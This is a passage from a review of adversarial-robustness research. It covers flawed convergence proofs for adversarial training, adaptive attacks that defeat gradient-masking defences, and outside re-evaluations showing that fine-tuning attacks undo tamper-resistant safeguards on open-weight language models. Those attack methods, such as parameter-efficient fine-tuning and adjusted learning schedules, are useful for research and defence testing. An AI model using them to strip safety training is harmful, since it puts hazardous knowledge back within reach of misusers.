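PGD may also miss the worst case. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives an example with one weight, where the loss is max(θx, 0)² and the attacker chooses x between −1 and 1. At θ = 1 the worst input is x = 1, with a loss of 1. But the attack's gradient is zero at x = 0, so a search that starts there stays there. The loss at x = 0 doesn't depend on the weight, so training doesn't change the weight either. The developer sees a loss of 0 and stops, though the worst-case loss is still 1.

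Mądry and colleagues acknowledged two gaps between the theorem and their networks. ReLU units make the loss non-differentiable at some points, but the researchers argued that training would never hit those points exactly. The more serious gap is that the theorem needs the true maximum, while PGD finds local maxima. They therefore applied the theorem to a smaller set of changes, within which the local maximum is the true one, but this gives a guarantee only against an attacker who stays inside that set.

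They also reported that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. This is good evidence that training does something useful. However, PGD's loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and it would also fall if the network were learning to resist PGD attacks in particular.

Later papers treated the theorem with varying care. *TEAM* (2020), which proposes an attack and trains against it, repeats that Danskin's theorem guarantees descent for continuously differentiable functions. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply because PGD doesn't solve the inner problem exactly, though its formula still assumes a single worst case. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) searches over probability distributions of changes instead of single changes. Danskin's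 theorem may not apply there because the set of distributions may not be compact, so the paper proves a replacement under its own assumptions.

### What happened when the proof was corrected

Latorre and colleagues used the correct reading of the theorem to design a method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It finds several harmful changes for each image and combines their gradients, using weights like the 0.7 and 0.3 above, chosen to give the steepest descent.

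If the lack of a true descent direction limits adversarial training, DDi should produce more robust networks. Results on CIFAR-10 partly supported this. In networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (which rescales a layer's signals using statistics of the current batch of images), robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and training was more stable. But Latorre and colleagues report that PGD still does better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, a common combination in practice, and that current theory can't explain why. Cevher's slides list batch normalisation, ReLU and momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) as ingredients that the theory doesn't cover.

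PGD training, whose proof was wrong, outperformed a method designed to fix it in a common setting. The counterexample removed one explanation of why PGD training works, but it didn't change the experimental results. The corrected theorem is sound, but its prediction was poor for networks that didn't meet its assumptions. It also concerns only a single step, and a steeper descent at each step doesn't necessarily lead to a better network at the end of training.

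A test of DDi on text shows another way a method can fail despite a proof. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Raina, Tan, Cevher and colleagues trained language classifiers on film reviews and attacked them with TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones. Adversarial accuracy was 17.8% with ordinary training and 56.5% with DDi. But the DDi model gave nearly 100% probability to almost every answer, so the attack got little information about which replacements were working. The researchers then divided the model's scores by a constant while searching for attacks, which makes the probabilities less extreme without changing the predicted class. Adversarial accuracy fell to 18.4%, barely above ordinary training.

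Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to DDi's gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradient before each step. When they added only this normalisation to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, adversarial accuracy rose to 47.2%, then fell to 18.8% after the same correction. Rescaling a gradient doesn't change its direction, so the descent theorem holds with or without it. These results show that an implementation detail can produce the whole measured gain even when a method's theorem is valid, though they don't show that the gains on CIFAR-10 were illusory.

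### Guarantees for shifted data

A different theorem avoids the problem of ties by penalising large changes. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, consider every data distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance ρ of the original. This distance is the lowest average cost of moving the data from one distribution to the other, given a cost c(z, z₀) for moving an example from z₀ to z. Searching over all such distributions looks hopeless, but the worst-case average loss has a simpler equivalent:

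$$\sup_{P:\,W(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[L(\theta,Z)]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\left\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim P_0}\left[\sup_z\{L(\theta,z)-\gamma\,c(z,Z)\}\right]\right\}$$

On the right, the attacker alters each example separately, with a penalty of γ per unit of cost. The equality holds under mild continuity conditions, and for any fixed γ the expression in braces is an upper bound on the left side. Sinha and colleagues fix γ and train on the altered examples.

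The second half of their theory concerns whether training can find those examples. If the cost is half the squared distance, the loss is smooth, and γ exceeds the loss's greatest curvature with respect to the input, then the penalised problem is strongly concave. It therefore has exactly one maximum, which gradient steps find quickly. Because the maximum is unique, Danskin's theorem gives a true gradient. Training then converges to a stationary point at the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent, but that point may not be the best solution because the problem isn't convex in the weights.

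The condition that makes the attack easy to compute also keeps it mild. For a loss of z²/2, which has curvature 1, the attacker moves an example at z₀ = 1 to 2 when γ = 2, but only to 1.11 when γ = 10. The greatest curvature is very hard to calculate for a deep network, so a developer who picks a moderate γ usually can't confirm that the condition holds. ReLU networks aren't smooth, so Sinha and colleagues used a smooth activation function instead. They claim to match or beat heuristic methods only for imperceptible changes.

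Their bound also covers a different threat from the pixel limit. The budget ρ is an average, so an attacker may distribute it unevenly across images. With ρ = 0.005, the attacker could move every image by a distance of 0.1, or move one image in a hundred by 1 and leave the rest unchanged. The bound also applies to the average loss, so it doesn't certify any particular image.

Researchers have since applied the approach to training language models on human preferences. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) use Wasserstein distance and a second measure of distance to protect against differences between the preferences in the training data and those of later users. They prove how much data is needed to learn the best parameters for these worst-case objectives. For large models, the objectives are too hard to minimise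 directly, so the training algorithms use approximations. The theorem about the exact objectives therefore doesn't automatically cover what the algorithms produce.

Group DRO considers only shifts that change the proportions of known groups. Its algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and takes a step on the weighted loss. This also handles ties for the highest loss, because the step mixes the gradients of several high-loss groups. Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex in the model's parameters, and the loss and its gradients are bounded, then averaging the parameters over T steps gives a model whose worst-group training loss is within a margin proportional to 1/√T of the best possible. Halving this margin therefore takes four times as many steps.

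Deep networks violate the convexity assumption, but the optimisation still succeeded. Under default regularisation, both group DRO and standard training classified nearly all training examples correctly, even in the worst group. Once a network fits every example, all groups have a loss near zero, so minimising the largest loss hardly differs from minimising the average. Group DRO therefore gained nothing on CelebA without the strong weight penalty. The penalty prevented a perfect fit, which left differences between the groups' training losses for group DRO to reduce.

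The theorem was about training loss, but the failure was a gap between training and test performance. This gap is hard to control for small groups. If a classifier is chosen without looking at the data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, puts its accuracy on 56 examples within 18 percentage points of its true accuracy, with 95% confidence. On all 4,795 Waterbirds training images, the margin would be 2 points. Even these margins don't apply to a trained network, because it was fitted to the examples.

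### Minimising one loss and claiming another

The number of errors doesn't change smoothly with a network's weights, so developers minimise a surrogate loss instead, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. If the network chooses a wrong class, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The average loss divided by ln 2 is therefore an upper bound on the error rate, and reducing the loss lowers that bound.

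The attacker also uses cross-entropy, and there the justification breaks down. Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, presents work of 2023 by Robey, Latorre and others on this problem. His earlier slides on robust machine learning illustrate it with a picture of a dog and two possible changes:

| | Dog | Cat | Frog | Clown | Cross-entropy | Network's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
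| First change | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | Cat |
| Second change | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.35 | Dog |

Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error, so an attacker who maximises it may not cause an error. Here the attacker picks the change that spreads the probability over all classes, and the network still answers correctly. A different change, with about half the loss, does cause an error.

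Robey and colleagues prove that the attacker can instead maximise the margin by which the best wrong class beats the correct one, and will still find an error whenever an allowed change can cause one. If some allowed change makes the network choose a wrong class, the margin there is positive, so the largest margin is positive too, and the change that attains it also causes an error. Their training method, BETA, searches for the largest margin separately for each wrong class, keeps the most successful attack, and then updates the weights to lower cross-entropy at that point. This makes training a non-zero-sum game, because the attacker and the developer optimise different quantities, whereas in the original formula the attacker gains exactly what the developer loses.

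The theorem doesn't require smoothness or convexity, but it requires the exact maximum of the margin, which BETA only approximates with gradient steps, as PGD does. On CIFAR-10, BETA runs nine searches per image, one for each wrong class, instead of one. The theorem covers only the attacker's half of the problem, so it doesn't show that updating the weights using the new attack lowers the worst-case error. It also doesn't rule out ties.

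Cevher reports that BETA avoids robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images declines late in training while robustness on training images keeps improving. Experiments can check this, but his curves estimate robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack, so stronger attacks might reveal a decline that PGD misses.

### Bounds for new data

Robust overfitting is a failure to generalise from training data to new data. Theorems about generalisation usually state that error on new data is at most the training error plus a gap. The most common way to bound the gap is uniform convergence, which takes the largest difference between training error and error on new data across every model that training might produce. The bound therefore holds for whichever model training does produce.

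The gap that a bound allows can easily be too large to be informative. Suppose a bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters divided by the number of training images. For the network of 17.2 million parameters that Mao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, this square root is about 18.5, or an error of 1,850%. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out. Researchers have replaced the number of parameters with finer measures, such as the size of the weights or their distance from their starting values.

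Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that refining uniform convergence bounds may not be enough to explain generalization. They construct a classification problem in which gradient descent trains a linear model to an error below some small ε on new data. They prove that, for this problem, every uniform convergence bound on the gap between training and test error is at least about 1 − ε, even the tightest possible bound, which considers only models that gradient descent is likely to produce.

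One of their experiments illustrates the reason. They trained a wide ReLU network to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The network classified new random points well. But when they moved each training point straight to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got almost all of them wrong. The moved points look like any other random sample from the two spheres, so a uniform convergence bound also has to account for the network's near-100% error on them.

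The moved points closely resemble adversarial examples, because they are only 0.1 from training points and the network misclassifies them even though it does well on average. Nagarajan and Kolter studied ordinary generalisation, so their theorem doesn't show that bounds for robust error must fail. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of argument, such as those based on how little the trained model changes when one training example is replaced. But a paper that explains its method's robustness with a uniform convergence bound should report the value of that bound for the network it trained. A bound that is far above 100% for both the new method and the baseline can't explain why one does better.

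### Four checks on a theorem

A theorem offered as evidence for a training method needs four checks: whether its assumptions hold in the experiments, whether it bounds the quantity the paper makes claims about, whether the bound is still informative when actual values are substituted, and whether the theorem predicts something an experiment could refute.

A theorem's assumptions are the easiest part to check, because they have to be stated in the theorem. Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2019) analyse adversarial training on linearly separable data, meaning data whose classes can be perfectly divided by a flat boundary. They show that gradient updates on adversarial examples reach a large margin in polynomially many steps, while gradient methods without adversarial examples may need exponentially many. Adversarial training may also need exponentially many steps if each round instead refits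 the classifier with an arbitrary procedure that minimises training error. These results help explain why gradient updates and adversarial examples work well together. However, CIFAR-10 is far from linearly separable in its pixels, so for a network trained on it the theorem can suggest an explanation but not provide a guarantee. An unmet assumption is most worrying where the proof relies on it heavily, as the descent argument relies on a unique worst case.

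Even when all its assumptions hold, a theorem may be about a different quantity from the one in the claim it is meant to support. In *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, Dabouei and colleagues (2022) prove that the convergence rate of their optimiser, ENGM, doesn't depend on the variance of the gradients, and conclude from this that ENGM is suitable for adversarial training. The theorem is about how quickly training converges, not how robust the trained network is. The paper's evidence for robustness comes from its experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

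Substituting numbers into a bound is quick and often settles whether the bound is useful. For example, a network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy loss of 2.30, for which the cross-entropy bound on the error rate is 332%. The bound drops below 100% only when the average worst-case loss is under 0.69, and the loss must be under 0.35 to guarantee robustness on half the images. A developer who has only measured the loss under PGD can't apply the bound, because the true worst-case loss may be higher.

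A theorem can be useful without giving an informative bound if it predicts which method will perform best and in which settings. *The best algorithm for adversarial training* argues that the training algorithm should match the geometry of the threat model. In a linear classifier, an attacker who may change every pixel by ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Ordinary gradient descent favours boundaries with a large margin in the usual straight-line distance, which corresponds to a short weight vector. But weight vectors of the same length can have very different sums of absolute weights. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the attacker can lower the score of a classifier whose weight vector has length 1 by 0.03 if all the weight is on one input and by 1.74 if it is spread evenly.

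The theory therefore predicts that gradient descent will generalise worse under a per-pixel limit than an algorithm designed for that limit, and that this disadvantage should disappear if the threat model instead limits the straight-line length of the change. Experiments could refute either prediction. DDi's theorem also made a refutable prediction, which held on smooth networks without batch normalisation but failed on the ReLU networks with it.

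## Testing against attacks designed for the method

Most robust training methods produce networks that verifiers cannot certify to a useful degree, so developers attack the networks and report the accuracy that remains. This accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a failed attack is informative only if it would probably have succeeded against a weak network.

### What makes a failed attack informative

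A defence should be tested by an attacker who knows how it works. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it and restricted only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive. The paper compares running a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data, which suggests that a developer who keeps adjusting the defence until the attack fails has invalidated the test.

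The attack also needs enough steps and restarts. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how long each attack took to converge. Restarts matter because success can depend on where the search begins. If one run has a 10% chance of finding a harmful change to an image, 20 independent runs have an 88% chance of finding at least one. If all 20 fail, the success rate per run could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

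Different attacks fail for different reasons, so a developer should run several and count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Suppose one attack makes the network misclassify 40 of 100 images and another makes it misclassify 40 of the other 60. Accuracy is 60% under each attack alone, but the network classifies only 20% of the images correctly under both.

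Some results shouldn't occur if an attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five of them, which developers can look for cheaply.

| Warning sign | Why it suggests that the attack is failing |
| --- | --- |
| One large step causes more errors than many small ones | Extra steps should improve the search |
| An attack without access to the network beats one with access | The better-informed attacker could have used the same attack |
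| Random changes cause errors where the gradient attack finds none | Following the gradient should beat guessing |
| A larger permitted change doesn't cause more errors | Every smaller change is still permitted |
| Accuracy stays above zero with no limit on the change | The attacker could swap in a picture of something else |

A model's accuracy under attack should never rise when the attacker is allowed to make larger changes to the input. If accuracy is higher when each pixel may change by up to 16/255 than when the limit is 8/255, the attack at 16/255 has missed changes that the attack at 8/255 found.

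A network that shows any of these signs needs to be tested with a better attack, but the list can miss networks that need one. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't cover every way a defence can make gradient attacks fail without being robust. Athalye and colleagues had themselves cautioned that the list might be incomplete.

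### Masked gradients

PGD uses the gradient to decide which way to move each pixel. A defence masks its gradients if they no longer give useful directions even though harmful changes still exist. PGD then fails, but an attacker who finds the directions another way will succeed.

Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, shows how this happens. It replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros before the image reaches the network. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.66 and 0.69 both become six ones followed by four zeros. Because a tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to find an attack. But a change from 0.69 to 0.71, which is well within 8/255, turns the seventh digit into a one, and this can still change the network's answer.

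Athalye and colleagues got round this with a technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which runs the network with the real encoding but computes the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp. The resulting directions are slightly wrong, but over many steps they are good enough for the attack to work.

Randomness can also mask gradients. If a defence resizes each picture at random before classifying it, the gradient for one size may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. A third cause is very long computation. PixelDefend, for example, repeatedly adjusts a picture to make it look more natural before classifying it. Tracing a gradient back through these adjustments can make it vanish or explode, and the smooth approximation solves that problem too.

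The study covered the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network without offering a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, under the threat models the developers had chosen. The table gives four of the results, for pixel changes of up to about 8/255.

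| Defence | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

The developers of the resizing defence had considered averaging over more random sizes and dismissed it as computationally impossible.

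The thermometer results already showed one of the warning signs. In the developers' own tests, adversarial examples made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% that remained after an attack with full access. The second row of the table matters most for training methods. Plain adversarial training kept about 50% accuracy under the same threat model, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. The developers had trained the network against an attack that the encoding weakened, and it never learned to resist a strong one.

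The two defences that didn't rely on masked gradients both used adversarial training. The PGD method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, close to its published figure, and they had already carried out all five checks in their original paper. The other method kept about 15%, but its developers had tested it with a strong attack and claimed no more than that.

Adversarial training can also mask gradients unintentionally. TRADES, a widely used variant, has separate loss terms for clean and altered images. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, cites work by Li and colleagues which found that TRADES masks gradients at certain batch sizes, learning rates and weightings of the two terms. A developer who tunes those settings using a weak attack may therefore choose the ones that mask gradients most.

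### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

After 2018, developers largely accepted that they had to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of an undefended network.

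The successful attacks needed no new techniques. They were also consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried, because a complicated attack is hard to diagnose when it fails. Many developers had reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without working out how to attack their own.

The attack often maximised the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. More steps and restarts can't make up for an inconsistent loss, such as cross-entropy in the earlier example of the dog picture.

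Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to mask gradients. It keeps only the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 1 and two neurons output 3.0 and 2.9, a small change to the picture can reverse their order, switching one neuron off and the other on. The network's output then changes so abruptly that the gradient at one point does little to predict the output at nearby points. In such cases, an attack that only compares outputs can work better than one that follows gradients.

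Several developers claimed that their defence became stronger when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, as had been true of thermometer encoding.

The failure of all thirteen defences isn't an estimate of how often published defences fail, because Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different ideas and left out any that they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen. But they didn't drop any after seeing the results, and all thirteen had passed peer review. The results do show that a paper can't establish robustness just by stating that it used an adaptive attack. Readers also need to know what the attack targeted and what else the developers tried.

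### What a fixed suite gains and loses

With a fixed suite of attacks, the developer doesn't make these decisions. The best known is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD with different losses. A third searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help the attack. It uses no gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it. The suite has no settings to tune, so a developer can't weaken it by accident.

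Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. As Talluri recounts, they measured lower accuracy under attack than the developers had reported for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

The main benefit of AutoAttack is that it makes results from different papers comparable. If two papers report accuracy under different attacks, a five-point difference may come from the attacks. Using AutoAttack with the same threat model in both papers rules this out. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks this way, though its scores are still upper bounds on robust accuracy.

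The drawback of a standard test such as AutoAttack is that developers know it in advance. A developer who tries 30 designs and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack score may have found the most robust design, or the one on which AutoAttack works worst. The second outcome can happen without any intention to cheat, and it becomes more likely as more groups compete on the same score.

Talluri cites two cases that show how far the suite can fall short. Guo and colleagues built an attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It handles losses with several terms, where the gradient of one term can outweigh the others and send the search in a poor direction. Kassis and colleagues studied defences that clean a picture with an image generator before classifying it. These defences had appeared robust because the tests computed gradients through the generator incorrectly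 and sampled too little of its randomness. Their robustness collapsed once both errors were corrected.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. On that view, AutoAttack is a good minimum test. A low score is strong evidence against a method, but a high score shows only that the method is worth testing with attacks designed for it.

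### Tamper-resistant training and its re-evaluation

The same problems have returned with language models, where an attack on the weights is a training run, so each attempt takes a lot of compute. The attacker chooses the data, learning rate, optimiser and number of steps, so there are a huge number of possible attacks.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran an unusually large set of tests for the field on TAR, the tamper-resistant training method introduced earlier. They fine-tuned their biosecurity model with 26 "adversaries", each a different combination of dataset, optimiser, learning rate, schedule, batch size and type of fine-tuning. For chemical security and cybersecurity they used 24. They repeated each attack with three seeds and reported the average.

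They also stated that the tests covered only fine-tuning, and that the protection varied against some learning rates and against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights instead of the whole model. They added some adversaries during development after finding attacks that broke earlier versions.

An attack with two stages of fine-tuning raised the model's biosecurity score to 58.7%, where guessing gives 25%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of this attack to training, the full version reached only 29.7%, and the average over all 26 adversaries fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. TAR can therefore learn to resist an attack that its developers know about. But that attack was no longer an independent test, and the improvement is little evidence of whether TAR can resist attacks that nobody has thought of.

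Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and a second method, RepNoise, which trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful material resemble random noise. They kept to the original threat models and used the developers' released weights. Small changes to the evaluation changed the conclusion about whether the methods were robust.

Randomness in fine-tuning can affect whether an attack succeeds. The RepNoise code presented the fine-tuning data in the same order every time, so Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs left the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one. They also reran three of the original attacks on TAR with five seeds each. The published accuracies were near chance for two of these attacks and about 45% for the third. Those figures fell within the range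 of the new runs, but the highest accuracy for each attack exceeded 60%, not far from the unprotected model's 70.5%. An attacker can repeat a run and keep the best model, so a security claim should be judged against the most successful run.

Attacks with the same settings also succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' own training code with a widely used library. The first released version of TAR scored about 25% on the standard multiple-choice test, roughly what random guessing would give. When the researchers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. A later version fixed this, but it also responded poorly to harmless biology questions.

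TAR's protection seems to have worked partly by disrupting the attacker's training. Under some settings, the first steps of fine-tuning produced very large gradients, and Qi and colleagues suspect the resulting updates damaged the model. When they used a schedule that avoided this, fine-tuning largely restored the biosecurity score every time. This closely resembles masked gradients, because the optimiser failed even though a solution existed. Fine-tuning on data that TAR was never meant to make the model forget also restored much of the score, which suggests that the knowledge had remained in the weights.

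Qi and colleagues also object to averaging results across attacks. They counted 28 attacks in an earlier version of the TAR paper. Twenty used the same dataset with different settings, and only two used the parameter-efficient method that largely broke the protection. In a hypothetical example, if 24 attacks leave a model at 30% accuracy and two raise it to 65%, the average is below 33%, even though an attacker using either of those two would recover most of the knowledge.

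Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of this and corrected two errors. Their training data had contained some of the material that the model was supposed to forget, which explained the model's sensitivity to the chat format. A fault in a software library had overridden their random seeds, so the data orders in the tests had all appeared in training. After fixing the fault, they confirmed that results varied at 1,000 steps of fine-tuning but reported that the protection remained consistent for 500 steps against nearly all adversaries.

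Tamirisa and colleagues therefore narrowed their claim from resisting up to 5,000 steps to resisting hundreds. Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, so they refute the original claim but not the revised one. TAR is still weak against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, as Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests show.

### A systematic search for attacks

TamperBench uses an automatic search instead of a list of hand-picked attacks. Hossain and colleagues took 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters and tampered with each in nine ways. Most of these were forms of fine-tuning, some of it on harmless data, and one altered the model's internal signals while it ran. The search tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model, for 7,560 trials in all. For five of the models, Hossain and colleagues used weights released by developers who had trained them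 with published defences, including TAR.

Each tampered model received a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. The search kept the most harmful configuration in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this cap, the search could pick a model that complies with every request but is too impaired to give useful answers. In one case, the uncapped search reduced a model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The MMLU-Pro measurement is fairly coarse because it used 560 questions. A score of 45% has a margin of error of about four points, nearly as large as the drop the cap allows, though asking the same questions before and after tampering reduces the error in the measured drop.

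Every model failed at least one test badly, with a worst score above 0.74. For undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. With the CRL defence, the worst score was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the same model without it. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model's MMLU-Pro score was about 18% before any tampering, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format.

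These results don't directly test TAR's main claim, because TamperBench measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests, while Tamirisa and colleagues concentrated on removing dangerous knowledge. Their own results for refusals were much weaker. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary model.

A defence might also fail because it was poorly tuned. To check this, Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against a weak attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On one model, tuning the defence Booster lowered the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defences still had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. An ablation using only the weak attack would therefore have shown a large gain for Booster that disappears against a stronger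 attack.

The defences may therefore help against careless or poorly equipped users, which is a legitimate but much smaller claim. Other work from 2025 and 2026 suggests similar limits. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that most of the defences they tested against hostile prompts failed once the attacker adapted to them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks can defeat defences against fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that even a model that resisted all fine-tuning wouldn't be tamper-resistant, because people who run it themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources.

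### Who has to supply the strong attack

Athalye and colleagues argue that developers who propose a defence must also try an adaptive attack on it, because a critic needs only one successful attack to refute the developer's claim that none exists. Qi and colleagues agree, and add that developers who can't test a broad claim should make a narrower one.

Developers have tried for years to attack their own methods, with poor results. Unlike critics, they have little reason to keep trying after an attack fails. They may also build the same mistaken assumption into both the defence and the attack. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on tamper resistance often report methods surviving thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best methods survive only several hundred when outsiders test them.

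If testing is left to critics, a method may remain unbroken only because nobody has attacked it, since critics choose which methods to examine and failed attacks are harder to publish than successful ones. A strict standard could also discourage early work. Tamirisa and colleagues regard the number and strength of the attacks a method survives as a measure of progress, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such methods may make attacks harder even when they don't stop a determined attacker. Tramèr and colleagues say some ideas behind the thirteen defences may have merit, but hold that a convincing claim needs a strong adaptive test.

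The better division of labour is for developers to make the first serious attempt to break their own defence and to release what outsiders need to make the next one. Complete source code was available for only four of the nine defences from ICLR 2018, but Tramèr and colleagues could get it for all thirteen defences they examined. They also contacted the developers of every defence before publishing, and all but one group replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked. Until outsiders have seriously tried to break a defence, its developer's failed attack deserves less weight than a failed attack by someone who wanted to break it.

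Outsiders need to try to break an open-weight model's safeguard before the model is released if anyone is going to rely on it. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a developer can't withdraw such a model once people have downloaded it, so an attack discovered later would work on every existing copy.

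## Tuning the baseline as hard as the new method

Proofs and strong attacks measure how robust a finished network is, but that robustness depends on tuning as well as on the training method. Developers often try many settings for their new method but run the baseline with default settings or copy its result from an earlier paper. The measured gain then includes the effect of the extra tuning.

Extra tuning can create a lead even when two methods are equally good. Suppose the settings make no real difference and each run's score varies independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. On average, a single run of the baseline will give its true score, while the best of 30 runs of the new method will be about 1.0 points too high, and the best of 300 about 1.4 points too high.

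Settings usually do make a difference, so the false lead can be much larger. Brigato, Barz and colleagues showed this in *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021), outside robust training, for image classifiers trained on very little data. With 500 training images from CIFAR-10, typical default values of the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) gave about 46% accuracy, while the best values gave about 58%. They then compared an ordinary classifier with eight specialised methods on six datasets. Every method used the same basic architecture and optimiser and had 100 or 250 tuning trials, depending on the dataset. The ordinary classifier beat seven of the eight methods and came close to the other.

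### When to stop training

In ordinary deep learning, test error tends to keep falling as training continues, so developers train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this harms adversarially trained networks. They report robust error, the share of test images that a network gets wrong after an attack (100% minus adversarial accuracy).

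In one experiment, a network was trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, and the learning rate was cut after 100 and 150 passes through the training images. Robust error on the test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. This pattern, called robust overfitting, also occurred on other datasets.

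| Dataset and pixel limit | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers), 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The timing suggests that smaller steps let the network fit the attacked training images too closely. But the networks still overfitted when the learning rate was lowered more gradually, and their lowest error was higher. Larger networks had lower robust error, but their final results were still much worse than their best.

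Robust overfitting makes the stopping point an important setting, and a difference in stopping points had distorted the comparison between PGD training and the TRADES variant of adversarial training. The developers of TRADES had reported a robust error of 43.4%, measured at a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training. Most researchers saw this as a substantial improvement on PGD training. When Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment, TRADES had a robust error of 44.1% at its best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end of training, compared with 51.4% for PGD training at the end. A TRADES network from the best checkpoint therefore leads a fully trained PGD network by about 7 points. Most of that lead comes from the stopping point, because the gap is only 0.8 points when both networks are fully trained.

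The paper's best-known comparison of the two methods at their best checkpoints gives errors of 43.2% for PGD training and 43.4% for TRADES, but the two figures come from different implementations of the attack. With the implementation that the TRADES developers used, the errors were 42.3% for PGD training and 43.4% for TRADES. With a slightly stronger one, they were 43.2% and 45.0%. PGD training's error is one or two points lower with both implementations, though stronger attacks could reverse the order.

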